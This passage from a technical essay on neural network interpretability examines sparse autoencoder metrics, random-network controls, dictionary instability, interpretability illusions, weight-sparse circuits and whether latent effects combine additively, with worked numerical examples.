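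Researchers can still answer one question and write as if they had answered another. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as saying more than the methods supported. For example, showing that removing a circuit changes a behaviour doesn't establish that it is *the* circuit for that behaviour. Pluralists can't defend such claims if researchers have to state their question in advance. If the question is how a network handles new combinations, an account that only labels its activations fails by pluralists' standards too.

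### Explaining the network by its training

In *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued that we should try to understand a network through its architecture, objective and learning rule, which is far easier than understanding it through the properties of its trained units. A programmer can use fewer than a hundred lines of code to specify all three for a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. Lillicrap and Kording suspected that the same holds for brains, and wanted neuroscientists to pay more attention to learning and development.

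The comparison favours the code less than it seems to. Most of the network's information about dogs and chairs comes from its training images, which are not part of the hundred lines. Nobody can tell from reading the code which combinations the trained network will get wrong, either. One would have to run the code and then study the resulting network.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, give this view its current form and include the data. In its basic form, training repeats one small step:

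new weights = old weights − η × (gradient of the loss)

The loss measures the network's errors on the training data, its gradient gives the direction in which changing the weights would increase the loss fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Researchers can measure everything in this process, but they have no way to predict where millions of such steps will lead. Simon and colleagues think a theory they call learning mechanics will eventually predict broad properties of trained networks from first principles, much as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule.

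Their examples also suggest that the data may matter more than Lillicrap and Kording's list implied. Some image generators with very different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, which is hard to explain by architecture.

Simon and colleagues say that interpretability researchers have mostly described which mechanisms networks have learned, and less often how and why those mechanisms form. They compare learning mechanics, the study of training, to physics and interpretability to biology, and hope that learning mechanics will do for interpretability what the theory of evolution did for biology. But they do not expect it to replace the study of features, because they say a theory of training will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

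### Two why-questions

Someone who asks "Why does Haiku break lines in the right places?" may want to know what in the trained model produces the breaks (Siegel and Craver's constitutive question) or why training produced such a model (their etiological question). The two answers are usually compatible.

Explaining one of Haiku's errors requires describing both its internal mechanism and its training. Gurnee and colleagues inserted the characters @@ into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line, and this disrupted the prediction of a line break. Some attention heads that normally attend to the previous newline now also attended to the @@, which explains how the error arises. The model probably learned this habit from programmers' records of changes to code, which use @@ as a marker after which one might well want to restart the character count. That would explain why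 @@ has this effect when most pairs of characters do not. Of 180 pairs they tried, only a few disrupted the prediction badly, and most of those also looked like code or separators.

The two kinds of answer can give competing explanations of a particular detail of a network. Haiku's representations of nearby positions are similar and those of more distant positions are opposed, but positions further away still become somewhat similar again. Gurnee and colleagues explain this pattern as a side effect of fitting many positions into few dimensions. The same pattern appeared when they simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, each attracted to its nearest neighbours and repelled by the rest. The attention heads also largely suppress the pattern's influence. If this explanation is correct, a feature account would be wrong to give the pattern a function, for example by concluding that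 the model treats those distant positions as related.

The simulation shows that the curve is an efficient arrangement, but not how training produces it. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small transformer as it learns to break lines of a single width. Early in training, removing the dimensions that would later hold the count made no difference. The curve then emerged fairly abruptly, just as the model began to predict breaks accurately, and the model came to depend on it increasingly. Researchers could see this only because they already knew which structure to look for, so here the explanation based on training relied on an account of the trained network.

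Which of the two questions matters more depends on how general an explanation one wants. A question about all networks of a kind, like Fodor and Pylyshyn's question about minds, has to be answered by looking at training, because a circuit in one model cannot show why others have it too. The circuit matters more for explaining a single model. If a theory of training predicted that Haiku stores a separate rule for each line width, and researchers found heads that handle every width in the same way, the theory would be wrong about Haiku.

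## Do the features belong to the model or to its data?

An account of how a network combines features assumes that the network has those features. Chughtai and Bushnaq argued that a sparse autoencoder may pick up structure in the activations that the model never uses. The scores that researchers usually report for a dictionary of latents are weak evidence about whether the model uses what the dictionary captures, so researchers have recently turned to stricter controls and to methods that start from the network's weights.

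### What the usual scores measure

The simplest score compares an autoencoder's reconstruction x̂ with the original activation x:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − mean of x‖²)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means that the autoencoder does no better than always giving the average activation.

Researchers also run the model on the reconstruction. They replace one layer's activations with x̂ and measure the loss, which here means how badly the model predicts the next token. Then they compare this with the loss when all those activations are zero:

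loss recovered = 1 − (loss with x̂ − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

If the normal loss is 3.0, and it rises to 3.2 with the reconstruction and to 5.0 with zeros, the score is 90 per cent. High scores are easy to get because zeros raise the loss so much. A stricter measure is how much training the model in effect loses. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* cites an autoencoder with 16 million latents on a single layer of GPT-4. GPT-4 predicted text only about as well with the autoencoder's reconstructions as it had after 10 per cent of its training.

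A label score applies to a single latent. One language model writes the latent's label, and a second model gets the label and some new passages. In the detection test, the second model tries to pick out the passages that activate the latent. In the fuzzing test, some tokens in the passages are highlighted, and the second model judges whether the latent activates on them.

Such a score measures whether someone who has read the label can predict when the latent fires, but not what the latent does. In the earlier example of network B, the label "a AND b" would get a perfect score for unit h, although nothing in the network uses h.

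A label can also be wrong about when a latent fires. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined a latent in Llama 3.1 8B that was automatically labelled "references to coffee" but fires on the letters "coff", including those in "coffin". Ordinary text mentions coffee far more often than coffins, so testing the label on randomly chosen passages could easily miss the mistake.

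### The best formula for a neuron

The limits of labels are easiest to see when the label is a logical formula. In 2020 Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas began to describe neurons in image classifiers by formulas such as "(cat OR car) AND white". They used pictures with the position of each object, colour and material marked, and looked for the formula that best matched the places where a neuron fires strongly:

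overlap = (places where the neuron fires and the formula is true) / (places where at least one of these holds)

If a neuron fires in three places, the formula is true in four, and they share two, the overlap is 2/5, or 0.4.

With more than a thousand concepts, there are too many formulas to try them all. Mu and Andreas added one concept at a time and kept only the best few candidates at each step, which can miss the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds it. For each partial formula, they calculate the highest overlap that any extension could reach, and discard the formula if another is certain to do better.

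They allowed up to three concepts, joined by AND, OR or AND NOT. In their hardest setting, the older method had chosen a different formula for 9 to 39 per cent of neurons, depending on the network. The guaranteed optimal formulas were only slightly better. For the ResNet network, the average overlap on the neurons where the two methods disagreed rose from 0.073 to 0.077. If a neuron and its formula cover equal areas, an overlap of 0.077 means they share only about 14 per cent of each area. No formula of this kind and length describes these neurons well, so the search was not the main problem.

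One of their examples shows that the data can be insufficient to choose between two formulas. The older method described a neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the new one gave "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The two formulas have the same overlap because no picture in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. For such a picture, the first formula predicts that the neuron won't fire and the second that it will. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second because the first adds a condition on ball pits that can't be tested on the dataset.

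Even if a formula fitted a neuron perfectly on every possible picture, we would know only when the neuron fires, not how earlier layers make it fire or whether later layers use it. In Craver's terms, the formula would be a phenomenal model of the neuron.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

If well-labelled latents reflect what a network has learned, an untrained network should not have them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several random versions. One was the model before any training. In another, they replaced every weight with random noise of the same mean and variance as the trained weights around it. A third had random layers but trained embeddings.

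As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had the same embedding twice. They then trained autoencoders on the activations of every version of the model and scored the labels of 100 latents from each.

In the largest model, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the control were close to chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. In the smaller models, the trained versions had better labels than the random ones.

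A random network can produce such latents because text is already sparse. Suppose that an embedding is x = Dz, where z lists the few properties that a word has out of many possible ones, and the columns of D are their directions. A random layer that multiplies by a matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

This is the same short list of properties, each with a new direction that an autoencoder can still find. Real layers do more than multiply, but in small simulations by Heap and colleagues, random nonlinear layers also preserved this sparsity and may have increased it.

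The latents in random networks were simpler, however. At every layer they fired mainly on one or a few tokens, whereas latents in the later layers of trained models fired on a wider range. Label scores do not capture this difference. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score is not evidence of learned features, but they do not claim that autoencoders fail to find any. A list of single-token latents describes the input text, so an account built on it would leave out whatever the network does with the words, including how it combines them.

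Language may also be an unusually favourable case for random networks. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that rare words often correspond to rare concepts, but a useful concept in chess, such as a knight fork, need not be rare.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the autoencoder rather than the language model. They first tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, four kinds of autoencoder each explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three found only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth,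 TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for each input, found 43 per cent. This test may be harder than the real task, because directions overlap more in 100 dimensions than in the thousands that language models have. Still, it shows that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding most of the true directions.

Korznikov and colleagues ran experiments on a real model, Google's Gemma 2 2B. They used fixed random values for either the latents' directions or the patterns that trigger them, and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. One test measured how well the single best latent identifies a concept, such as a programming language. Another checked whether latents from "Tokyo" could change the country that the model associates with Paris without changing other facts, such as the language people speak there.

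| Test | Fully trained | Random directions | Random triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Identifying a concept with one latent | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact but not others | 0.72–0.74 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The first row comes from a different kind of autoencoder than the other two. Random directions did as well as trained ones at identifying concepts. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

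A milder version let each direction move up to 37 degrees from its random starting point. It nearly matched the fully trained autoencoders, with 0.79 for explained variance and 0.88 against 0.90 for labels. It sometimes did better at changing facts. Korznikov and colleagues take this as evidence that the tests cannot show that features are meaningful. But a direction that moves 37 degrees can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point, while two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The milder version can therefore learn a great deal, so the fully random versions are the fairer comparison. They did clearly worse on two of the three tests in the table, which means that training adds something those tests detect.

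Some other tests seem less useful. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin) audits SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for autoencoders, and advises against two tests that measure the effects of removing latents.

### Dictionaries that change from run to run

An autoencoder that finds the model's own features should find them again if researchers train it a second time. Paulo and Belrose (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They kept the model, the text and its order the same, and changed only the autoencoder's random starting weights. They counted a latent as shared if one in the other dictionary closely matched both what triggers it and its direction. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent were shared. On a smaller model they trained nine dictionaries, and about 35 per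 cent of the latents in one appeared in none of the other eight.

Latents with good labels did not always reappear in another dictionary. One latent fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865, but its best match in another dictionary was almost unrelated to it.

The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask and colleagues, who had found that many latents break down into simpler ones, also moved latents from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved the reconstruction, which shows that larger dictionaries capture information that smaller ones miss, as well as dividing up what they contain. Others made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated latents already there.

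More training data helps, but reconstruction scores are a poor guide to how much it helps. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on different amounts of data and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was nearly as good, but only 2 per cent of the latents closely matched those in the 500-million-token run, compared with 29 per cent with 50 million tokens.

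The evidence on features that recur across training runs is more encouraging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, though most latents reappeared either nearly always or hardly ever. Removing stable latents harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Labels for stable latents more often described phrases and broader meanings, while the word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of labels for unstable latents and 11 per cent of those for stable ones.

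Together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not just noise. Two people can describe positions on the same flat map using different axes, one measuring north and east, the other north-east and north-west. Similarly, the model may have a stable region for which the autoencoder's axes depend partly on chance. An account of how the model combines latents from such a region should not depend on those axes.

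Stability alone doesn't show that a latent belongs to the model, since a method can make the same mistake every time. Paulo and Belrose found TopK autoencoders less stable than an older kind, yet in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, TopK recovered far more of the true directions than any other kind tested. Gerasimov and colleagues' stronger evidence is that removing stable latents made the model's predictions worse.

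### What interventions add

Steering can show that a latent affects what a model writes. Ronge and colleagues steered a different coffee latent, from a middle layer of Llama. Given the prompt "My favorite drink is", the model normally wrote about margaritas, but it wrote about coffee when they strengthened the latent. When they weakened it, the model no longer wrote "100% Arabica coffee" in response to a prompt about a Swedish breakfast drink from Brazil. Steering a latent for regret and sadness made the model continue happy openings as sad stories, and steering one for lists made it describe photosynthesis in a labelled list.

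Other tests went less well. A latent labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fired on exposure in photography, and weakening it suppressed the word there too. Weakening the "coff" latent in a sentence about a funeral made the model write words like "casket" instead of "coffin". In that case, the effect of steering matched the pattern of activation and showed that the label was wrong. Ronge and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common each outcome is. They found that steering worked best in the middle layers. In early layers it tended to make the output chaotic, and in late ones it had little effect.

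Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, summarise larger comparisons in which asking a model to mention a concept worked better than steering it with a latent, and simple classifiers detected concepts at least as well as autoencoders did. They argue that autoencoders are more useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for. These comparisons matter less than they might seem to for the question of which features a model has, because developers train models to follow instructions. A latent could be real and still control the output less well than a request does.

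A more serious problem is that an intervention can work on a direction that the model does not use. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described this in 2023 as an interpretability illusion. It can arise in a network with only three hidden units, which takes a number x and returns it unchanged:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x; output = 2h₂ + h₃

The network's output is 2h₂ + h₃. Since h₂ is zero for every input and h₁ has no effect on the output, the network uses only h₃. Suppose a researcher patches along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, from a source input of 5 into a base input of 1. The base activations are (1, 0, 1) and the source activations are (5, 0, 5). The difference along her direction is (2, 2, 0), so the patched activations are (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is what she would expect if the direction stored x.

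The same happens for every pair of inputs, so this direction would get a perfect score in the swap test for causal abstraction. The patch takes information from h₁, which varies with the input, and moves it into h₂, which affects the output. Patching either unit alone would change nothing, because h₁ has no effect and h₂ never varies.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others objected that some good explanations also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the cases in real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. A real feature does not become illusory just because later layers ignore part of its direction. In the small network, though, the direction is clearly wrong despite its perfect score. A researcher could discover this by checking whether the patched activations resemble any that occur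 normally, since h₂ is never 2 on an ordinary input.

### Starting from the weights

Some researchers avoid these problems by looking for parts in the weights that do the computing. Lucius Bushnaq and others at the company Goodfire do this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each piece multiplies the direction u by how far the incoming activations point along v. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs for each token. Training favours a set of pieces in which only a few are needed for each token and the others can be removed, wholly or partly and in any combination, with almost no change to the output.

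Pieces should count as unnecessary only if they can be removed in any combination, because their effects can cancel. If one piece adds 1 to a score and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score. A test that only removed all the supposedly unnecessary pieces together would wrongly discard both. Bushnaq and his colleagues therefore search during training for the combinations whose removal does the most damage.

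Bushnaq and his colleagues applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, and obtained about 10,000 working pieces, of which the model needed about 205 for each token. With all the pieces, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only those identified as necessary using the method, it was about 2.94, roughly what the original had reached after 12 per cent of its training. Harmful removals found by a brief search changed the output moderately, but those found by a search eight times as long destroyed the model's predictions. Some of the pieces must therefore matter in ways the method missed, although the researchers doubt that a good decomposition should withstand every such attack. They also changed how the model predicts emotions by editing its weights by hand.

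Unlike latents, these pieces add up to the model's weights, so they must describe more than its activations. But there are infinitely many ways to split a matrix, and this method selects one partly by which pieces the model needs on a given body of text. The data could therefore still influence how the weights are divided.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained models on Python code that were designed to be easier to take apart. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the network that could do the task with everything else held at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing the circuits from the otherwise intact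 network severely harmed performance.

One circuit determines whether a string in code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another indicates whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. In a simplified version, two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. But two among forty give only 0.05, so the circuit predicts one closing bracket for a long nested list that needs two. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the model made it. Ordinary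 models of similar ability made it too, which suggests that they may count brackets in a similar way.

In *weight-sparse* models, each connection in an account corresponds to a weight that anyone can look up. Difficulties remain because some nodes take part in several tasks, especially in the more complex circuits. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights and finds that a substantial share of the nonzero ones can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary models.

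Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of equal ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to rival the most advanced models. A circuit in a sparse model also explains only that model unless it can be linked to an ordinary one. To make that link, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker on a second task.

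The most direct test of whether features belong to a model would be to keep the model fixed and change the data. Researchers could derive one set of features from its activity on legal documents and another from its activity on novels. Where both kinds of text require the same computation, such as verb agreement, the model's own features should appear in both sets. They should disappear when the weights are random, and methods that start from weights should find the same features as methods that start from activations. If the features changed with the text even though the computation did not, they would belong to the data. It is also possible that several quite different sets would pass all these tests, in which case the model would have no single set of features of its own, as Williams and colleagues suspect.

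## Do the separate effects of features predict their joint effect?

Even if every latent in a dictionary matched a feature that the model really uses, a researcher would still have to find out what the features do together. She might remove "red" and record the change in the model's output, do the same for "square", and add the two changes to predict the effect of removing both. If such predictions are right, a short list of separate effects is enough to predict the effects of a huge number of combinations. Otherwise, she has to measure each combination, and her account only lists the results.

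### Adding directions and adding effects

Features combine in the activation, where their directions add up. Their effects combine in the later layers, which compute something from that sum. Effects may fail to add even when the directions add perfectly. Take two features that are each either 0 or 1, and a later neuron that computes

ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1)

With both features on, the neuron's output is 1. Removing either feature alone lowers it to 0, a drop of 1. Removing both also lowers it to 0, so the joint drop is 1, although the separate drops add up to 2.

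Directions can also interfere with each other before any later layer acts on them. *ORBIT* (2026), a paper on steering a model towards several traits at once, reports a cosine similarity of 0.46 between "casual" and "empathetic", and of −0.45 between "concise" and "expert". If each direction has length one, adding both "casual" and "empathetic" moves the activation 1.46 units along "casual" instead of 1. Adding "concise" and "expert" moves it only 0.55 units along "concise". Anyone who knows the directions can calculate this overlap in advance, but finding out how later layers combine two features requires studying or running those layers.

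Many feature accounts assume that one can ignore such complications. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, call the assumption independent additivity. It holds if one can understand each feature alone, and if the explanation of several features together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations:

explanation(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ) ≈ explanation(z₁) + explanation(z₂) + … + explanation(zₙ)

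Adding labels means listing them, so "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" together describe a big blue bouncy ball. Ayonrinde and colleagues think interpretability needs this kind of additivity because people cannot keep track of every possible interaction. A dictionary of 25,000 latents, the size of one they discuss for GPT-2, has about 312 million pairs.

They point out that an ordinary sparse autoencoder has the property automatically, because its decoder adds one vector for each active latent. They conclude that we can understand what steering with one latent will do without understanding the others. That doesn't follow, because the decoder guarantees only that the vectors add. For the ReLU neuron above, the effect of each feature depends entirely on the other.

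### Measuring what single effects miss

In October 2026, Haotian Ma, Ziye Mei and Frederic Sala tested the assumption in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*. For each prompt, they took the model's activation at one layer and one token and picked the 16 latents most active there. They removed the contributions of some of these latents and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Then they ran the later layers and recorded a single score, such as how strongly the model preferred the right form of a verb to the wrong one.

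Sixteen latents have 2¹⁶ = 65,536 subsets. Ma, Mei and Sala run 384 of them, chosen by keeping each latent with probability one half. They use 256 of these runs to fit a formula with 17 numbers, a constant c and one effect e for each latent:

predicted score = c + sum of the effects e of the latents that remain

They test the formula on the other 128 runs. The additivity residual is the share of the variance that the formula fails to explain:

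residual = average of (score − predicted score)² / variance of the score

The residual is 0 when single effects predict every score and 1 when they do no better than always guessing the average.

| | Sum | AND | Exclusive OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score with neither latent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score with one latent, whichever it is | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score with both latents | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Best additive prediction for neither, one, both | 0, 1, 2 | −1/4, 1/4, 3/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
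| Average squared error | 0 | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| Variance of the score | 1/2 | 3/16 | 1/4 |
| Residual | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

For AND, keeping a latent raises the average score from 0 to 1/2, so the best formula gives each latent an effect of 1/2, but it is wrong by 1/4 for every subset. For exclusive OR, the average score is 1/2 with or without a given latent, so the formula gives both latents an effect of zero and predicts none of the variation in score. Adding a number for the pair would remove the error in both cases. With 16 latents there are 120 pairs, so the pairwise formula has 137 numbers.

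### Small residuals in late layers

Ma, Mei and Sala measured the residual in 57 settings, each a combination of model, layer and behaviour. The median was above zero in every setting. As a check, they replaced the later layers with a linear readout, and the median was then practically zero. But the residual was often small. Their 18 main tests covered six behaviours, including verb agreement, copying a name and recalling a fact, at one fairly late layer in each of three models (Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). The median residual in these tests lay between 1.5 and 8.2 per cent, so an additive formula captured more than 90 per cent of the variance. Recalling facts was less additive than verb agreement or copying in all three models.

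Effects were less additive in earlier layers. At the earliest layers sampled, medians ranged from 11 to 32 per cent. Some of this difference is unrelated to the latents, because a later layer has fewer layers after it that could make the effects interact. If the remaining computation were linear, the residual would be zero for any set of directions.

To find out whether the autoencoder's own directions matter, the researchers cut the same part of the activation into different pieces. With three contributions A, B and C, for example, one could use

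(2A − B + 2C)/3, (2A + 2B − C)/3, (−A + 2B + 2C)/3

These random mixtures have the same sum as A, B and C and span the same space. The original latents had a lower median residual than the mixtures in all 18 tests. In Mistral, the gap was large for verb agreement (2.2 against 12 per cent) and negligible for comparing numbers (6.5 against 6.6 per cent).

This is some evidence that latents match divisions in the model's own computation, which Chughtai and Bushnaq doubted. However, random mixtures are a weak comparison, because nobody would propose them as features. Comparing the latents with those from a different dictionary, or with the model's neurons, would be a harder test. Across six autoencoders for one layer of Gemma 3 1B, adding up the latents' separate effects did not predict their joint effects better when the autoencoder had a better reconstruction score.

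Including pairs improved the predictions in all 18 tests. Ma, Mei and Sala measure accuracy by rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual scores on subsets kept out of the fitting. On average, it rose from 0.978 to 0.996. Using the additive formula to pick the highest-scoring subset would give a score short of the best by 2.7 per cent of the range of scores, compared with 0.5 per cent using pairs. The extra numbers in the formula do not alone explain the improvement, because in every test formulas with 120 random triples in place of the pairs typically did worse.

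### What the experiment holds fixed

This result is limited evidence about new inputs, because Ma, Mei and Sala fit the formula separately for each prompt and keep the text, layer, token and 16 latents fixed within it. A latent's effect might therefore be quite different from one sentence to the next. The formula would also count any interaction between one of the 16 latents and something outside them as part of the latent's own effect, since everything outside them stays fixed. A more informative test would fit the effects on "yellow shovel" and "red bucket" and then use them, without refitting, to predict the effects on "red shovel".

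The fitted effects also differ from the ones researchers usually measure. In the AND example, removing either latent from the intact activation lowers the score by 1, so someone who added these effects would expect removing both to lower it by 2. The formula gives each latent an effect of 1/2, and these add up to the actual joint fall of 1. A small residual therefore shows that some additive formula fits on average, but not that one can predict joint removals from single ones.

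The residual also depends on how much the experimenter changes. For number comparison in Gemma 3 1B, it was 4.6 per cent with six latents and 8.7 per cent with twenty. When the researchers removed only half of each contribution, the residual fell in eight of nine cases. This is to be expected of almost any smooth function, because a short enough stretch of a curve is nearly straight.

The effects were much less additive when the researchers used latents for steering. They took 16 latents that others had published for improving Llama's answers on MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions. They steered with 1,024 subsets of these latents and measured accuracy on 1,400 questions for each. The additive formula reached a rank fidelity of only 0.587. Adding terms for pairs of latents raised it to 0.779 but left 39 per cent of the variance unexplained. In chemistry, the pair terms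 raised rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71, but in law they lowered it from 0.51 to 0.42, perhaps because the larger formula fitted noise in scores from only 100 questions.

Joint effects are harder to predict in steering. Each of the 16 directions enters at a different layer, so the later ones act on a computation that the earlier ones have already altered. An answer is also either right or wrong, so a direction may be too weak to change it alone but enough to change it when combined with another. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports that some single latents even steered a model better than all the selected latents together, and suggests that the weaker latents interfered with the stronger ones.

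### Yellow shovels

Even if the effects of latents were perfectly additive, we could not use them to predict which latents a new phrase will activate. If latents combine simply, those for "yellow shovel" should be roughly the union of those for "yellow" and "shovel". Bolik and colleagues tested this expectation in August 2026 and found that adjectives switch off many of a noun's latents.

They first checked that autoencoders can behave this way. They built artificial activations from up to 100 known directions in 50 dimensions and trained autoencoders on them. They then compared the latents active when two features were both present with those active when each was present alone. Suppose one feature activates latents 1 and 2, the other activates 3, 4 and 5, and both together activate 1, 3, 4 and 6. Three latents are in both the expected set (1 to 5) and the actual set, and six are in at least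 one of them, so the overlap is 0.5. The overlap in the experiment was mostly between 0.8 and 1. It was lower for very small dictionaries, mainly because expected latents were missing, and it was also high in 1,000 dimensions when the dictionary was sufficiently large.

Real models behaved differently. Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 series of phrases with up to five adjectives before a noun, put them into sentences like "This is a yellow shovel", and examined only the noun's tokens. The noun typically lost 20 to 60 per cent of its latents. This loss grew by about 20 percentage points from the first adjective to the fifth, and more slowly after the second. They found broadly the same pattern in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

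Around 80 per cent of the lost latents that had been active earlier in the computation were close to zero at the noun, and few were strongly negative. Bolik and colleagues conclude that the model had removed them there without actively suppressing them, and that it may still be using many of them. They doubt that overlap between directions could cause such large losses. The losses could also occur because a specific latent replaces a general one, as when "blue square" replaces "square", but autoencoders designed to reduce such replacement showed similar trends.

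In their view, a longer phrase does not simply add latents to those already active for the shorter one. This seems right about the latents, but its implications for the model's concepts are less clear. Some of the autoencoders keep a fixed number of latents active, so every new latent must displace an old one. The longer phrase also puts an adjective between "a" and the noun, so a latent for nouns that directly follow an article should switch off even though the object is the same. Counting such harmless losses would require reliable labels for the lost latents, but their automatic labels scored slightly lower than those of the latents that stayed active.

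### Dictionaries with interaction terms

One could also build the interactions into the dictionary. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, use the example of "Starbucks". An ordinary autoencoder can have a separate latent for the company, which hides any connection with simpler features. Or it can activate "star" and "coffee", but then it cannot distinguish the company from a star and some coffee that happen to occur together. PolySAE keeps the usual encoder and adds products of latents to the decoder:

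x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + Σ zᵢzⱼdᵢⱼ + Σ zᵢzⱼzₖdᵢⱼₖ

The direction dᵢⱼ contributes only when latents i and j are both active. A dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, far too many to learn a separate direction for each. Each latent therefore gets a short list of numbers, 64 in the GPT-2 version. Multiplying two latents' lists entry by entry gives the weights for 64 shared directions, and the weighted sum of those directions is dᵢⱼ. This makes the autoencoder only about 3 per cent larger.

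Koromilas and colleagues tested how well the single best latent identifies a property of a text, such as its language or topic. On average, PolySAE scored about 8 points higher out of 100 than ordinary autoencoders, with similar reconstruction error, though it gained less than a point in one comparison on Gemma 2 2B. The strength of an interaction between two latents barely correlated with how often they occur together (0.06), so the interaction terms do more than record common pairs. A language model rated 70,000 of the stronger pairs and judged that 12 per cent matched a combined concept very closely.

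It is less certain that the interaction terms describe anything GPT-2 does. In a steering test, pushing GPT-2 along PolySAE's directions for "Canada" and "oil" made it write about the Keystone XL pipeline. The corresponding directions from an ordinary dictionary made it write about the Trans Mountain pipeline, which also carries Canadian oil. PolySAE's directions did better for 21 of 27 concepts. But Koromilas and colleagues added only the two single directions, dᵢ + dⱼ, and left out the interaction term, dᵢⱼ. The test therefore suggests that training with interaction terms improves the single latents, but it doesn't test the terms themselves. The terms also only help reconstruct an activation, which GPT-2 may have computed differently. For example, it may recognise "Starbucks" from its tokens without ever combining stars and coffee.

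### When an account with many interactions still explains

A decoder like PolySAE's lacks independent additivity by Ayonrinde and colleagues' standard, because what a latent contributes depends on which others are active. They are right that the number of interactions can become unmanageable. Sixteen latents have 120 pairs and 560 triples, and a formula with terms of every size would need 65,536 numbers, one for each subset. Such a formula could fit any results, so it would be equivalent to a table of them. The formula that stops at pairs is much better, since it uses 137 numbers to predict the results for thousands of subsets that nobody has run.

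Counting terms is still a poor way to judge an explanation. In addition modulo 113, every answer remains possible when we know only one of the two numbers. The answer depends entirely on how the two numbers interact, yet a line of trigonometry explains how the network gets all 12,769 sums right. Exclusive OR has the worst possible residual, but we can explain it simply as "one but not both".

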